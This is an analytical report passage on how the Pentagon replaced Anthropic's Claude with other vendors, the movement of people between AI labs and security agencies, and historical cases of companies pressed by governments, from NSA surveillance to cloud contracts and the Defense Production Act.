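Seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had predicted. But removing a model doesn't require replacing it, so an office that returned to Excel or abandoned a task would count as having left Anthropic. Even so, the Pentagon took its only classified frontier model out of service during a war, which is hard to reconcile with Dubach's description of switching costs as "close to prohibitive". Anthropic's head start of a little over a year on the military's classified networks made leaving slow and unpopular but did not prevent it.

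### What users said of the replacements

Michael told reporters in September that the move had "been great". He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, far faster than either. In March, the IT contractor whom Reuters interviewed had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may have been right when they spoke, since the models may have changed in those six months.

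Other officials spoke to Vincent about GenAI.mil at the same conference. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed the government's set-up more than its choice of model, because GenAI.mil could not connect to an email inbox or let users build their own software on it. The complaint is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini is a worse model than Claude.

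The second official also said that users could not build agents on GenAI.mil. According to Warren's July letter to Hegseth, the Pentagon had announced in May that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The two statements may refer to different kinds of agent. Warren had already criticised the Pentagon for citing only usage as evidence of success, and the number of agents deployed does not show that they save anyone time.

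### Four contracts but one model

Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He argued that if that model had fallen behind its rivals, troops would have had a worse tool.

By mid-July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But in February 2026 the military was using the Google, OpenAI and xAI models only for unclassified work. A second contract does not protect a buyer from losing its first supplier until the second product has passed the buyer's security checks and people are using it.

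GenAI.mil had the same weakness. The Pentagon launched it with Gemini in December 2025. By late February, Anthropic was the only one of the four labs that had not agreed to supply the service (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Yet Grok and ChatGPT did not appear on it until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). For more than eight months, Gemini was the only frontier lab's model on a service that the Pentagon described as open to several. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used the service, so Google had time to build a large user base before its rivals arrived.

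The new models overlap a good deal. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes ChatGPT Mil as an assistant for everyday tasks and Grok for Government as a way to make military users more productive quickly. A user who loses one can probably do at least ordinary office tasks with another.

### xAI and the eight agreements

The Pentagon began signing other suppliers for classified work before it expelled Anthropic. Its agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's company, to use Grok in classified systems became public on 23 February. A signed alternative can give a buyer bargaining power well before it is ready to use, and this agreement supported Hegseth's claim the next day that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Nobody had yet shown that Grok could take over Claude's work, and Stanley's remarks in March suggest that it could not do so quickly.

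OpenAI signed on 27 February and Google on 27 April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks, at IL6 and IL7. The companies were SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements permit "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon presented them as a way to prevent "vendor lock". It had used similar reasoning when it replaced JEDI with a cloud contract shared by several suppliers.

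Only three of the eight agreements, those with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, gave the Pentagon a frontier lab's model. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly sell the cloud services on which models run. Reflection had not released a model. The agreements were meant to create competition, but the ban on Claude reduced the number of frontier models the Pentagon could choose from, from four to three.

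The terms are mostly secret. Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full contracts by 20 July. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same wording, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic in February, and how xAI's February agreement differed from the May ones. Her other questions were what safeguards the contracts contain on surveillance and autonomous weapons, whether talks with any other company had failed, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection.

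The second of those questions matters most for Anthropic's case. If another lab obtained a limit that the Pentagon told Anthropic it could never accept, then the Pentagon was objecting more to the company than to the limit. OpenAI's published terms come close to such a limit. They restrict both surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they tie the weapons restriction to existing law and policy. Outsiders cannot tell whether any lab obtained stricter limits without seeing the other contracts.

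### Fewer risks for the buyer, less leverage for each lab

Having several suppliers makes it cheaper for the government to lose one, which weakens each supplier's power to insist on limits. Suppose an agency uses one model, and replacing it would cause seven months of disruption at $10 million a month. The agency should accept any limit on use that costs it less than $70 million. If a second model is already approved and running, so that the switch takes only two months, the agency should accept only limits that cost it less than $20 million. The second model makes losing the first supplier $50 million cheaper for the agency, and reduces the lab's bargaining power by the same amount even if the lab's model and terms stay the same.

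Anthropic was in the stronger of these two positions in February, and the Pentagon still refused its terms. Either officials thought the two prohibitions would harm them more than the disruption would, or they were also considering the harm if every other lab asked for the same terms. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) suggests a further motive, citing a source familiar with the dispute who said that senior officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance for a public fight. A lab that relies on being hard to replace is assuming that officials will weigh the consequences calmly.

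In mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI were each negotiating separately with the Pentagon while it threatened Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). For unclassified military work, all three had already agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. If they had all insisted on Anthropic's two prohibitions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them to get a frontier model for its classified networks. Once one lab had signed, the others risked losing the work to it.

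Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors were calling defence AI start-ups in the weeks after the ban. These firms are unlikely to match a frontier lab's general model, but they can take over particular tasks, which reduces the lab's leverage over those tasks.

Warren argues that the Pentagon used its talks with other suppliers to press Anthropic into dropping its limits, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would have that effect. The report is good evidence that some officials welcomed the pressure, but not that it was the reason for the agreements. The Pentagon had just discovered that it had only one classified model, so it would have wanted more suppliers anyway, and signing them would have weakened Anthropic regardless of intent. The report does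 suggest that some officials saw Anthropic's exclusion as something to bargain over, although Hegseth had called it final.

Having several suppliers arguably makes a lab safer as well as weaker. If the military can carry on without a particular model, the government has less reason to force the company to provide it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic when Claude was the only model of its kind on classified networks, and such a threat would be harder to justify now. But having alternatives also makes it easier for the government to punish a company, and the D.C. Circuit has since upheld the exclusion. In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026).

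### Wanting Mythos while banning Claude

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were seeking access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic gave government partners access, used its own resources to secure critical software at no charge to national security customers, and was in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use the model. These facts are in the court record, and the government did not dispute them.

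The evidence that agencies used Mythos comes from news reports that Lin cites, which say that the White House budget office was setting up rules to let agencies use it and that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some of its staff's access to Anthropic's products only weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so its use is harder to reconcile with the ban, and it is unclear whether the agency had stopped using Mythos by 5 October. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

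The administration was still divided in September. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Pentagon could hold its position on Claude because other models could do most of the same work. Mythos still gave Anthropic some bargaining power that its older contracts and workflows had not, because officials who wanted the model could not get it from any of the eight companies that signed in May. That power lasts only as long as Anthropic's technical lead, and by Michael's own account the leading model changes every month, and perhaps every week.

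## People who move between AI companies and the security agencies

People who have worked for both an AI company and a security agency keep their knowledge and contacts even if the Pentagon cancels a contract or replaces a model. Executives from AI companies now hold part-time Army commissions, and former heads of security agencies have joined the labs as directors or advisers. There is little public evidence that these people win contracts for their companies or make it harder for a lab to refuse the government, though critics often infer both.

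### Executives in uniform

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore four technology executives into a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, as lieutenant colonels. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted them as part-time senior advisers on "targeted projects", and hoped other technologists would also serve without leaving their careers.

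*Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (Baker, 2026) reports that the unit's members can work remotely and must serve at least 112 hours a year, about two hours a week. They hold the rank of lieutenant colonel, which most officers take more than a decade to reach. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) notes that a lieutenant colonel is senior in an ordinary unit, but that in the Pentagon it is often the lowest rank that gets someone into a meeting.

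The rules on conflicts of interest were unclear at first. Two weeks after the ceremony, Military.com reported that the four would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon. An Army spokesman said only that they would not make purchasing decisions. On 1 July the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. According to MeriTalk, the group cited the federal law that bars employees from matters in which they have a financial interest, and warned that the officers might use confidential government information to help their employers.

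A year later, the Army described stricter rules to DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Members must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from choosing suppliers. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar could not work on "any program AI" as a reservist and had helped manage talent instead.

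These rules govern what the officers do for the Army but do much less about what they learn there. Sankar can stay out of every AI purchase and still hear from generals which problems worry them most, and he will still know this when he returns to Palantir. The rules also make him less useful to the Army, because they keep him away from the subject he knows best.

### What the unit has done

The U.S. Army (2026) credits the first four officers with influencing its analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in its own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones. Miller added that they helped the Army place software developers in operational units and adapt self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea. The Army is the only source for these results and has given few details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the officers contributed.

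OpenAI received its $200 million prototype agreement three days after Weil took his oath. The timing looked bad, but the two sides must have negotiated most of the agreement before he joined the unit. A month later Anthropic, Google and xAI, which had nobody in the unit, received agreements with the same ceiling. Meta had an officer in the unit but was not among the eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May 2026. This is a tiny sample, but it doesn't suggest that membership decided who got a contract.

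In June 2026 the Army added three officers, one from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and one a former executive of the social network Reddit. None came from a frontier lab. By then the Army had cut the time needed to commission a civilian expert from more than 18 months to about six, and in November the Navy was planning to recruit technologists through a similar unit, according to *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026). This is path dependence on the government's side, since the first unit made later recruitment easier, but it has not tied the armed forces more closely to any particular lab.

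### Former officials at the labs

OpenAI (2024) announced on 13 June 2024 that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command, had joined its board. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on the company's critical safety and security decisions. OpenAI said it wanted his expertise to protect its supercomputers and the files that contain its models, and to better understand how AI can help with cyber defence, but it did not mention government sales.

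Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI again and said there was only one reason to appoint an NSA director, according to Roytburg (2024). Snowden was inferring OpenAI's motive. An interest in government work is plausible, since OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use five months before the appointment. But foreign spies also want to steal OpenAI's models, which is a good reason to hire someone who spent years stopping them.

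On 2 November 2026 OpenAI named Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, as senior counselor for national security modernization. He will advise on how AI can strengthen security, particularly among American allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand "the operational needs of global national security institutions". As secretary, he commissioned the second group of Detachment 201 officers and pushed the Army to buy commercial software.

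OpenAI hired Driscoll, the former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said OpenAI was continuing a trend of hiring officials to strengthen its business with the government (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). But Driscoll resigned after months of tension with Hegseth, so he may have little influence with the Pentagon's current leaders. Federal law generally bars departing senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, though they can explain to a new employer how the department works. There is no public evidence that Driscoll favoured OpenAI while in office, and the Pentagon's AI office, not the Army, awarded OpenAI's prototype agreement.

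Anthropic recruited former officials too. In August 2025 it announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members included former acting secretary of defense Patrick Shanahan, former CIA deputy director David Cohen, and two former senators, Republican Roy Blunt and Democrat Jon Tester. Anthropic wanted their advice on uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and on standards for responsible use.

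Six months later the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The council did not protect the company from this, nor did it stop Amodei from refusing the Pentagon's terms. Its members could only advise, and their knowledge of the government came from earlier years. Hegseth and Michael had no obvious reason to listen to them.

### How people could draw a lab in

Staff with security clearances could give a lab a reason to keep taking government work. Someone who has spent three years running a model on a secret network cannot describe much of that work to an ordinary employer, and may have learned skills that the lab's commercial teams do not need. If the lab leaves classified work, it has to find these people other roles or lose them.

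This probably matters less for engineers than for managers. A good AI engineer can find other work, and one with a clearance can move to another contractor. People who run government sales, security or relations with an agency have more to lose if the contracts end, because their jobs depend on them, and their advice influences whether the company signs the next one. At Google in 2017, the executive in charge of government sales told colleagues that Project Maven would lead to larger contracts. But Google left Maven, so such managers do not always get their way.

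People who move also bring information about what a customer will want next. A former official may know which offices have money, which problems commanders complain about and which projects are likely to fail. OpenAI gave this as one of Driscoll's duties, so at least one lab is on record as wanting such knowledge, but there is no public record of how it affects sales. The prototype agreements also gave all four labs briefings on the Pentagon's plans, which reduces the advantage any one lab gains from a single hire.

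Officials might treat a company gently because they hope to work there. This is hard to prove, since an official who approves a contract may simply think it is a good one. Amazon's bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, is an unusually well-documented example. Deap Ubhi left Amazon for a Pentagon technology team, worked on the early plans for JEDI, and then went back to Amazon. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2020 that he had concealed his job talks with the company, but that his brief role had given Amazon no advantage. By then Amazon had already lost the contract to Microsoft. Suspicion continued after the contract ended. In December 2025 Grassley (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to the inspector general about two other people in the case who had consulted for Amazon's cloud business.

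If a cleared manager recommends a classified project, most of the lab's staff cannot learn enough about it to disagree. The board may not be able to either, because the clearance rules allow a company to exclude directors from classified matters. A director who once ran an intelligence agency would be easier to clear than most, so the other directors might rely on that person's view of what the agencies are doing. Such a director might also be the only one able to recognise illegal surveillance. OpenAI's announcement of Nakasone's appointment gives no indication of whether he would review classified contracts, so both possibilities are speculation in his case.

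### Evidence from the wider defence industry

Officials were moving to contractors long before the frontier labs existed. In *Defense Contracting* (2008), the GAO found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen. In a 2021 report, *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, it counted about 1,700 such officials at 14 large contractors in 2019. The two counts covered different numbers of companies, so they do not show whether the practice was growing. They show that it is normal in the industry, but not whether these people won contracts for their employers or simply had useful experience.

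A few economists have tried to measure whether well-connected directors help companies win government contracts. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compares contracts before and after Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections. Companies whose directors had Republican ties received significantly more contracts after the election, and companies with Democratic ties received fewer. The companies had chosen their directors before the election, so the result is hard to explain by successful contractors hiring well-connected people. But the study concerns ties to a party across all federal purchasing, so it is only indirect evidence about a retired general on a lab's board. It does fit Anthropic's experience, since most of the benefit came from being connected to whoever held power.

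*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) studied share prices when presidents nominated people from companies to senior Pentagon posts. Those companies' shares rose more than overall market movements would predict, while those of close competitors did not. Shares also rose when companies hired former officials. Investors evidently expected the connections to be profitable, but they could have been wrong, and the study did not measure contracts.

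These findings matter because people from technology companies and their investors now hold senior government posts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists names as examples Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, who came from Anduril, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who came from the AI company Scale AI. Steve Feinberg, who ordered Maven into the permanent budget, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. The Bulletin also reports that Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner at an investment firm that backs Reflection, which won a place on the Pentagon's classified networks before it had released a model. These ties are a good reason for Congress to ask how the Pentagon chose these companies, though they don't prove favouritism.

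Advisers can also change the rules in ways that help a whole industry. In 2019, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, recommended wider use of prototype agreements while chairing the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Those agreements later became the labs' main way into military work. A conflict-of-interest rule that covers only gains to one company would miss this influence, because every technology company benefits.

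### The case for exchange

An agency that does not understand a technology is likely to buy and oversee it badly. Someone who had put a model on a classified network could have told Michael, before Hegseth signed the finding against Anthropic, that the company had no way to disable Claude in the middle of a battle. Michael had been a senior executive at Uber, so a background in the technology industry is not enough by itself, and the government needs people who have done this particular work.

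Most of the nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com supported the idea behind Detachment 201 but criticised its launch. Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that a war in the Pacific would require more people like its members, including logistics experts from companies like UPS and FedEx. The Pentagon already uses outside consultants, many of whom keep ties to the defence industry, and its Standards of Conduct Office publishes a guide to the ethics rules for them. Miller argues that the executives should be in uniform because soldiers treat someone who shares their risks differently.

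People who move between government and AI companies can also strengthen oversight of a lab. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which now governs safety practices across OpenAI. His government experience comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models but does not buy weapons or run military operations, so he knows how a government examines models.

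Governments could avoid many conflicts of interest by hiring experts full time and making them sell their shares, but low government pay is a serious obstacle. Sankar sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024. A part-time officer of his rank earns roughly $10,000 a year, and he has pledged his pay to an Army charity. The Army can probably recruit someone like him only by letting him keep his job at Palantir.

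## What companies did when a government pressed them in a crisis

Contracts, clearances and former officials give a government people to call when it wants something urgently. Whether a company can still refuse depends on what it agreed to earlier, what the law allows and what the government can do to it afterwards. American telephone companies faced such requests after the September 2001 attacks. Cloud companies faced a related problem during the war in Gaza, as did AI labs in 2026, when their models found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet.

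### The NSA and the telephone companies

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect calls, emails and records about them without the court orders that the law normally required. He renewed the order every 30 to 45 days and signed the last of 43 authorisations in December 2006. The NSA needed help from telephone and internet companies because they owned the equipment that carried the traffic.

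In 2008 Congress ordered the agencies' inspectors general to review the programme, including the part that companies had played. According to DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general, the government released a partly declassified version of the review only after The New York Times sued for it. That version has less information about the companies than about any other subject. The timeline by the Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) lists dozens of briefings for members of Congress and judges, but no letters to companies.

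A working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, fills much of this gap, though it identifies the companies only by letter. The NSA sent its first requests on 16 October 2001, according to emptywheel's *Working thread NSA IG report* (2013), a blogger's notes on the leaked text. Companies A, B and C carried 39%, 28% and 14% of international calls into and out of the United States, so the NSA could reach about 81% of these calls by signing up all three. The Week's *3008 Selectors* guesses that Company A was AT&T and Company B was Verizon.

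Companies A and B had long-standing arrangements to help the NSA collect foreign communications that crossed the United States. Soon after the attacks, before Bush had signed anything, both asked the agency how they could help. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calling records and offered the records to the NSA through an existing programme. The NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested that the company offer them to the FBI instead.

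The earlier ties clearly sped up the request, because the companies already had staff with clearances, equipment in place and contacts at the NSA. But the companies made their offers within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and patriotism or fear could have led them to do so without any earlier ties. The NSA's heavy reliance on these relationships is stronger evidence of path dependence. General Keith Alexander, who became the agency's director in 2005, said that ending the relationships would leave American signals intelligence "irrevocably damaged".

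### The companies that did not join

At least three other companies did not take part. The NSA asked Company F for email content. The company wanted a letter from the attorney general certifying that the programme was legal. Its chief executive agreed to help, but the company stayed out because it was worried about liability. Company G's general counsel wanted to consult outside lawyers. The NSA decided that telling more people about the programme was too risky and dropped the request.

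In early 2002 the NSA asked Company E for calling records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Its chief executive agreed on 11 February, and the company proposed a way to copy the records. The NSA sent its first formal letter on 26 February, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that later sued AT&T over the programme. Talks continued into 2003, when the company's general counsel decided against providing the records.

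According to the draft, NSA staff told companies that taking part was voluntary and understood that some would consider the legal risk too high. The NSA had reason to describe it that way, but the draft records no penalty for any of the three companies.

The companies that joined had to rely on the government's assurance that the programme was legal. The NSA told them by letter that the president had authorised it and that the attorney general had found it lawful. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later told investigators that it was important for the companies to know the attorney general had approved. Yet in March 2004 the White House counsel signed one authorisation in place of the attorney general. The companies' lawyers could hardly have judged the programme's legality themselves, since even the NSA's own inspector general was turned away by the vice president's lawyer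 when he asked to see the legal opinions in December 2003.

### Qwest's disputed claim

Qwest was the main local telephone company in Utah, so Company E was probably Qwest. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the company had refused to give the NSA its customers' calling records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive until June 2002, said Nacchio had refused because the government had no warrant and did not want to seek one.

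In court papers unsealed in October 2007, Nacchio claimed that at a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, the NSA had made a request he thought illegal. He said that after he refused, the agency kept Qwest out of a large project to modernise the NSA's computer systems.

If Nacchio's claim is true, Qwest is the clearest known case of an agency punishing a telephone company for saying no, but the evidence is weak. Nacchio was fighting a conviction for selling shares while he knew that Qwest was likely to miss its targets. Part of his defence was that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the difference, so he needed to explain why they had not come. The judge kept most of the classified material out of the trial, and no court tested the claim.

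The leaked draft also fits badly with Nacchio's account of refusal. If the draft's Company E was Qwest, the chief executive who agreed to cooperate in February 2002 was Nacchio. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that Qwest had helped with monitoring around the Olympics. Nacchio may have refused one request and accepted a narrower one, which would make both accounts partly true.

Qwest had classified contracts and hoped for more, so it risked losing business by refusing the government. It refused anyway, though it is unclear when. Its earlier ties did not determine its decision, because its general counsel could still stop the project. Lawyers at AT&T and Verizon presumably had the same power but did not use it.

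### Immunity

After newspapers exposed the programme, customers filed more than 40 lawsuits against telephone companies. The companies could have owed large damages, because federal law sets a minimum payment for each person whose calls a company unlawfully hands over. Congress then protected them from these suits in the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008.

The Act requires a judge to dismiss a case if the attorney general certifies that the company acted on a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. The letters the NSA began sending in October 2001 therefore became the companies' legal defence. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, an appeals court upheld the main part of that decision in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

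Supporters of immunity reasonably argued that a company should not have to second-guess a written assurance from the government during an emergency, and that without protection no company would help next time. But immunity removed the main reason Companies E, F and G had for staying out. Companies can expect Congress to protect them if they help in the next crisis, and they gain nothing by being careful and refusing. These incentives apply to the whole industry, including firms with no earlier ties to the NSA.

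Refusing also became legally harder. The government's request in 2001 was voluntary, but the 2008 Act lets it order communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages, with a secret court to hear objections. Yahoo had fought a similar order under a temporary law passed in 2007. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its challenge and complied.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

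Israel's military moved large amounts of data to American cloud companies before and during the war in Gaza. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, with much of the data in the Netherlands. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

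Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company had relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, and had not read the customer's data.

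Microsoft could switch services off because the contract allowed it and the computers were in its own buildings. It could also see how much storage the customer used and where, but it still learned of the problem from journalists. A lab whose model runs on a classified network usually has none of these advantages.

The cut-off was also limited. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, so the cut-off probably did not stop the surveillance.

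No Israeli official is known to have demanded in the summer of 2025 that Microsoft keep providing its services. Employees, campaigners and the press were pressing it to stop. Microsoft could also afford to lose the business, because Israel's defense ministry was a small customer for a company of its size. The cut-off is therefore good evidence that a supplier can refuse a government in wartime when its terms and technology allow it, but weaker evidence about a supplier that depends on that government.

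### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. On 29 October 2025, the same three outlets described its terms, based on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. The companies had reportedly agreed not to suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use broke their standard terms. A company that suspended or restricted service would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

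Officials reportedly wrote the clause because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to withdraw. They secured it four years before a campaign of that kind moved Microsoft to act, while the two companies were competing for the work and had the most reason to agree.

The documents also described a coded warning. If a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, the company would pay Israel an amount that matched the foreign country's telephone code. For the United States, whose code is +1, the payment would be 1,000 shekels.

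Amazon and Google denied evading their legal obligations. Amazon said it had no process for getting around secrecy orders. Google called the suggestion of illegal activity absurd and said its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Israel's finance ministry said it did not compel companies to break the law. These replies mostly concern the coded warning. Google's statement about its policies is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on restricting service, unless the contract changes how those policies usually apply, which can't be determined without its full text.

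Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus. According to the Guardian's sources, its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. If so, refusing helped lose Microsoft a large contract in 2021 but preserved the freedom it used in 2025 on a smaller one. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that freedom all at once when they signed the Nimbus contract. Their case is closer to Klein's account of hold-up than to a slow series of steps, except that the customer protected itself in advance against the supplier.

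### The labs report a weakness in encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI approached the US government themselves in 2026, months before either said anything in public. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings.

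The public first heard of the findings from the government on 2 December, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards.

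Neither the companies nor the government named the weakened methods or explained whether the discoveries break them or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the alarming speculation that resulted. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm that speculation. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements that day.

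Keeping a serious flaw quiet until people can fix it is normal practice in computer security, even among companies with no government contracts. Anthropic's handling of another finding suggests that it based its decisions more on the danger than on the government's wishes. Days earlier, it had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical, so publishing it was safe, whereas the withheld findings concern systems that people use today.

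Contracts did not determine whom the labs told, either. Anthropic worked closely with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, while still under the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. Its earlier briefings on the Mythos model had given it contacts in government, but the NSA is the obvious place to take such a finding anyway, since few other organisations have the mathematicians to judge it. The NSA also breaks codes, so a weakness that it knows about and foreign governments do not is useful to it until everyone has moved to the new standards. It therefore has mixed motives when it advises on timing. There is no evidence that it delayed the warning for that reason.

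### A request to pause

The government seems to have asked AI companies to pause some research as well as keep quiet about it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks began in the summer, after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration wanted the pause partly because it feared China would steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

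VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not identify the models or his sources, so his account needs confirmation. The joint statement is consistent with it, because the companies' arguments would be a natural reply to officials who had asked them to stop. They argued that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

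If the report is right, the labs have accepted a form of approval that no contract or statute requires. The consequences of refusing are unknown, because no lab is known to have refused openly. But every lab had seen what happened to Anthropic in February, and a company that ignored the NSA and then suffered a theft would have few defenders in Washington.

An earlier accord on internal controls had already begun to work as a standard that officials could cite when they wanted cooperation on encryption. Trump and six AI companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums it up as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police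 yourselves". Less than ten weeks later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the companies must act responsibly in the public interest "as they committed" in the accord.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

A lab that refuses a government request may then be ordered to comply. Officials most often mention the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. Congress passed the act during the Korean War and has to renew most of its powers periodically. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* traces its use from steel and ships to aluminium, titanium, medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic and, most recently, strategic minerals.

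The Act's main power lets the government label a contract as necessary for national defence, and the supplier must then accept it and fill it before other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Deliberately disobeying is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Act also protects a company from liability for what it does to comply, much as the 2008 law protected the telephone companies.

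Other parts of the Act let the government lend money, promise purchases and demand information. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 executive order that made companies report on the training of very large AI models, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A 1948 law on military conscription still lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses.

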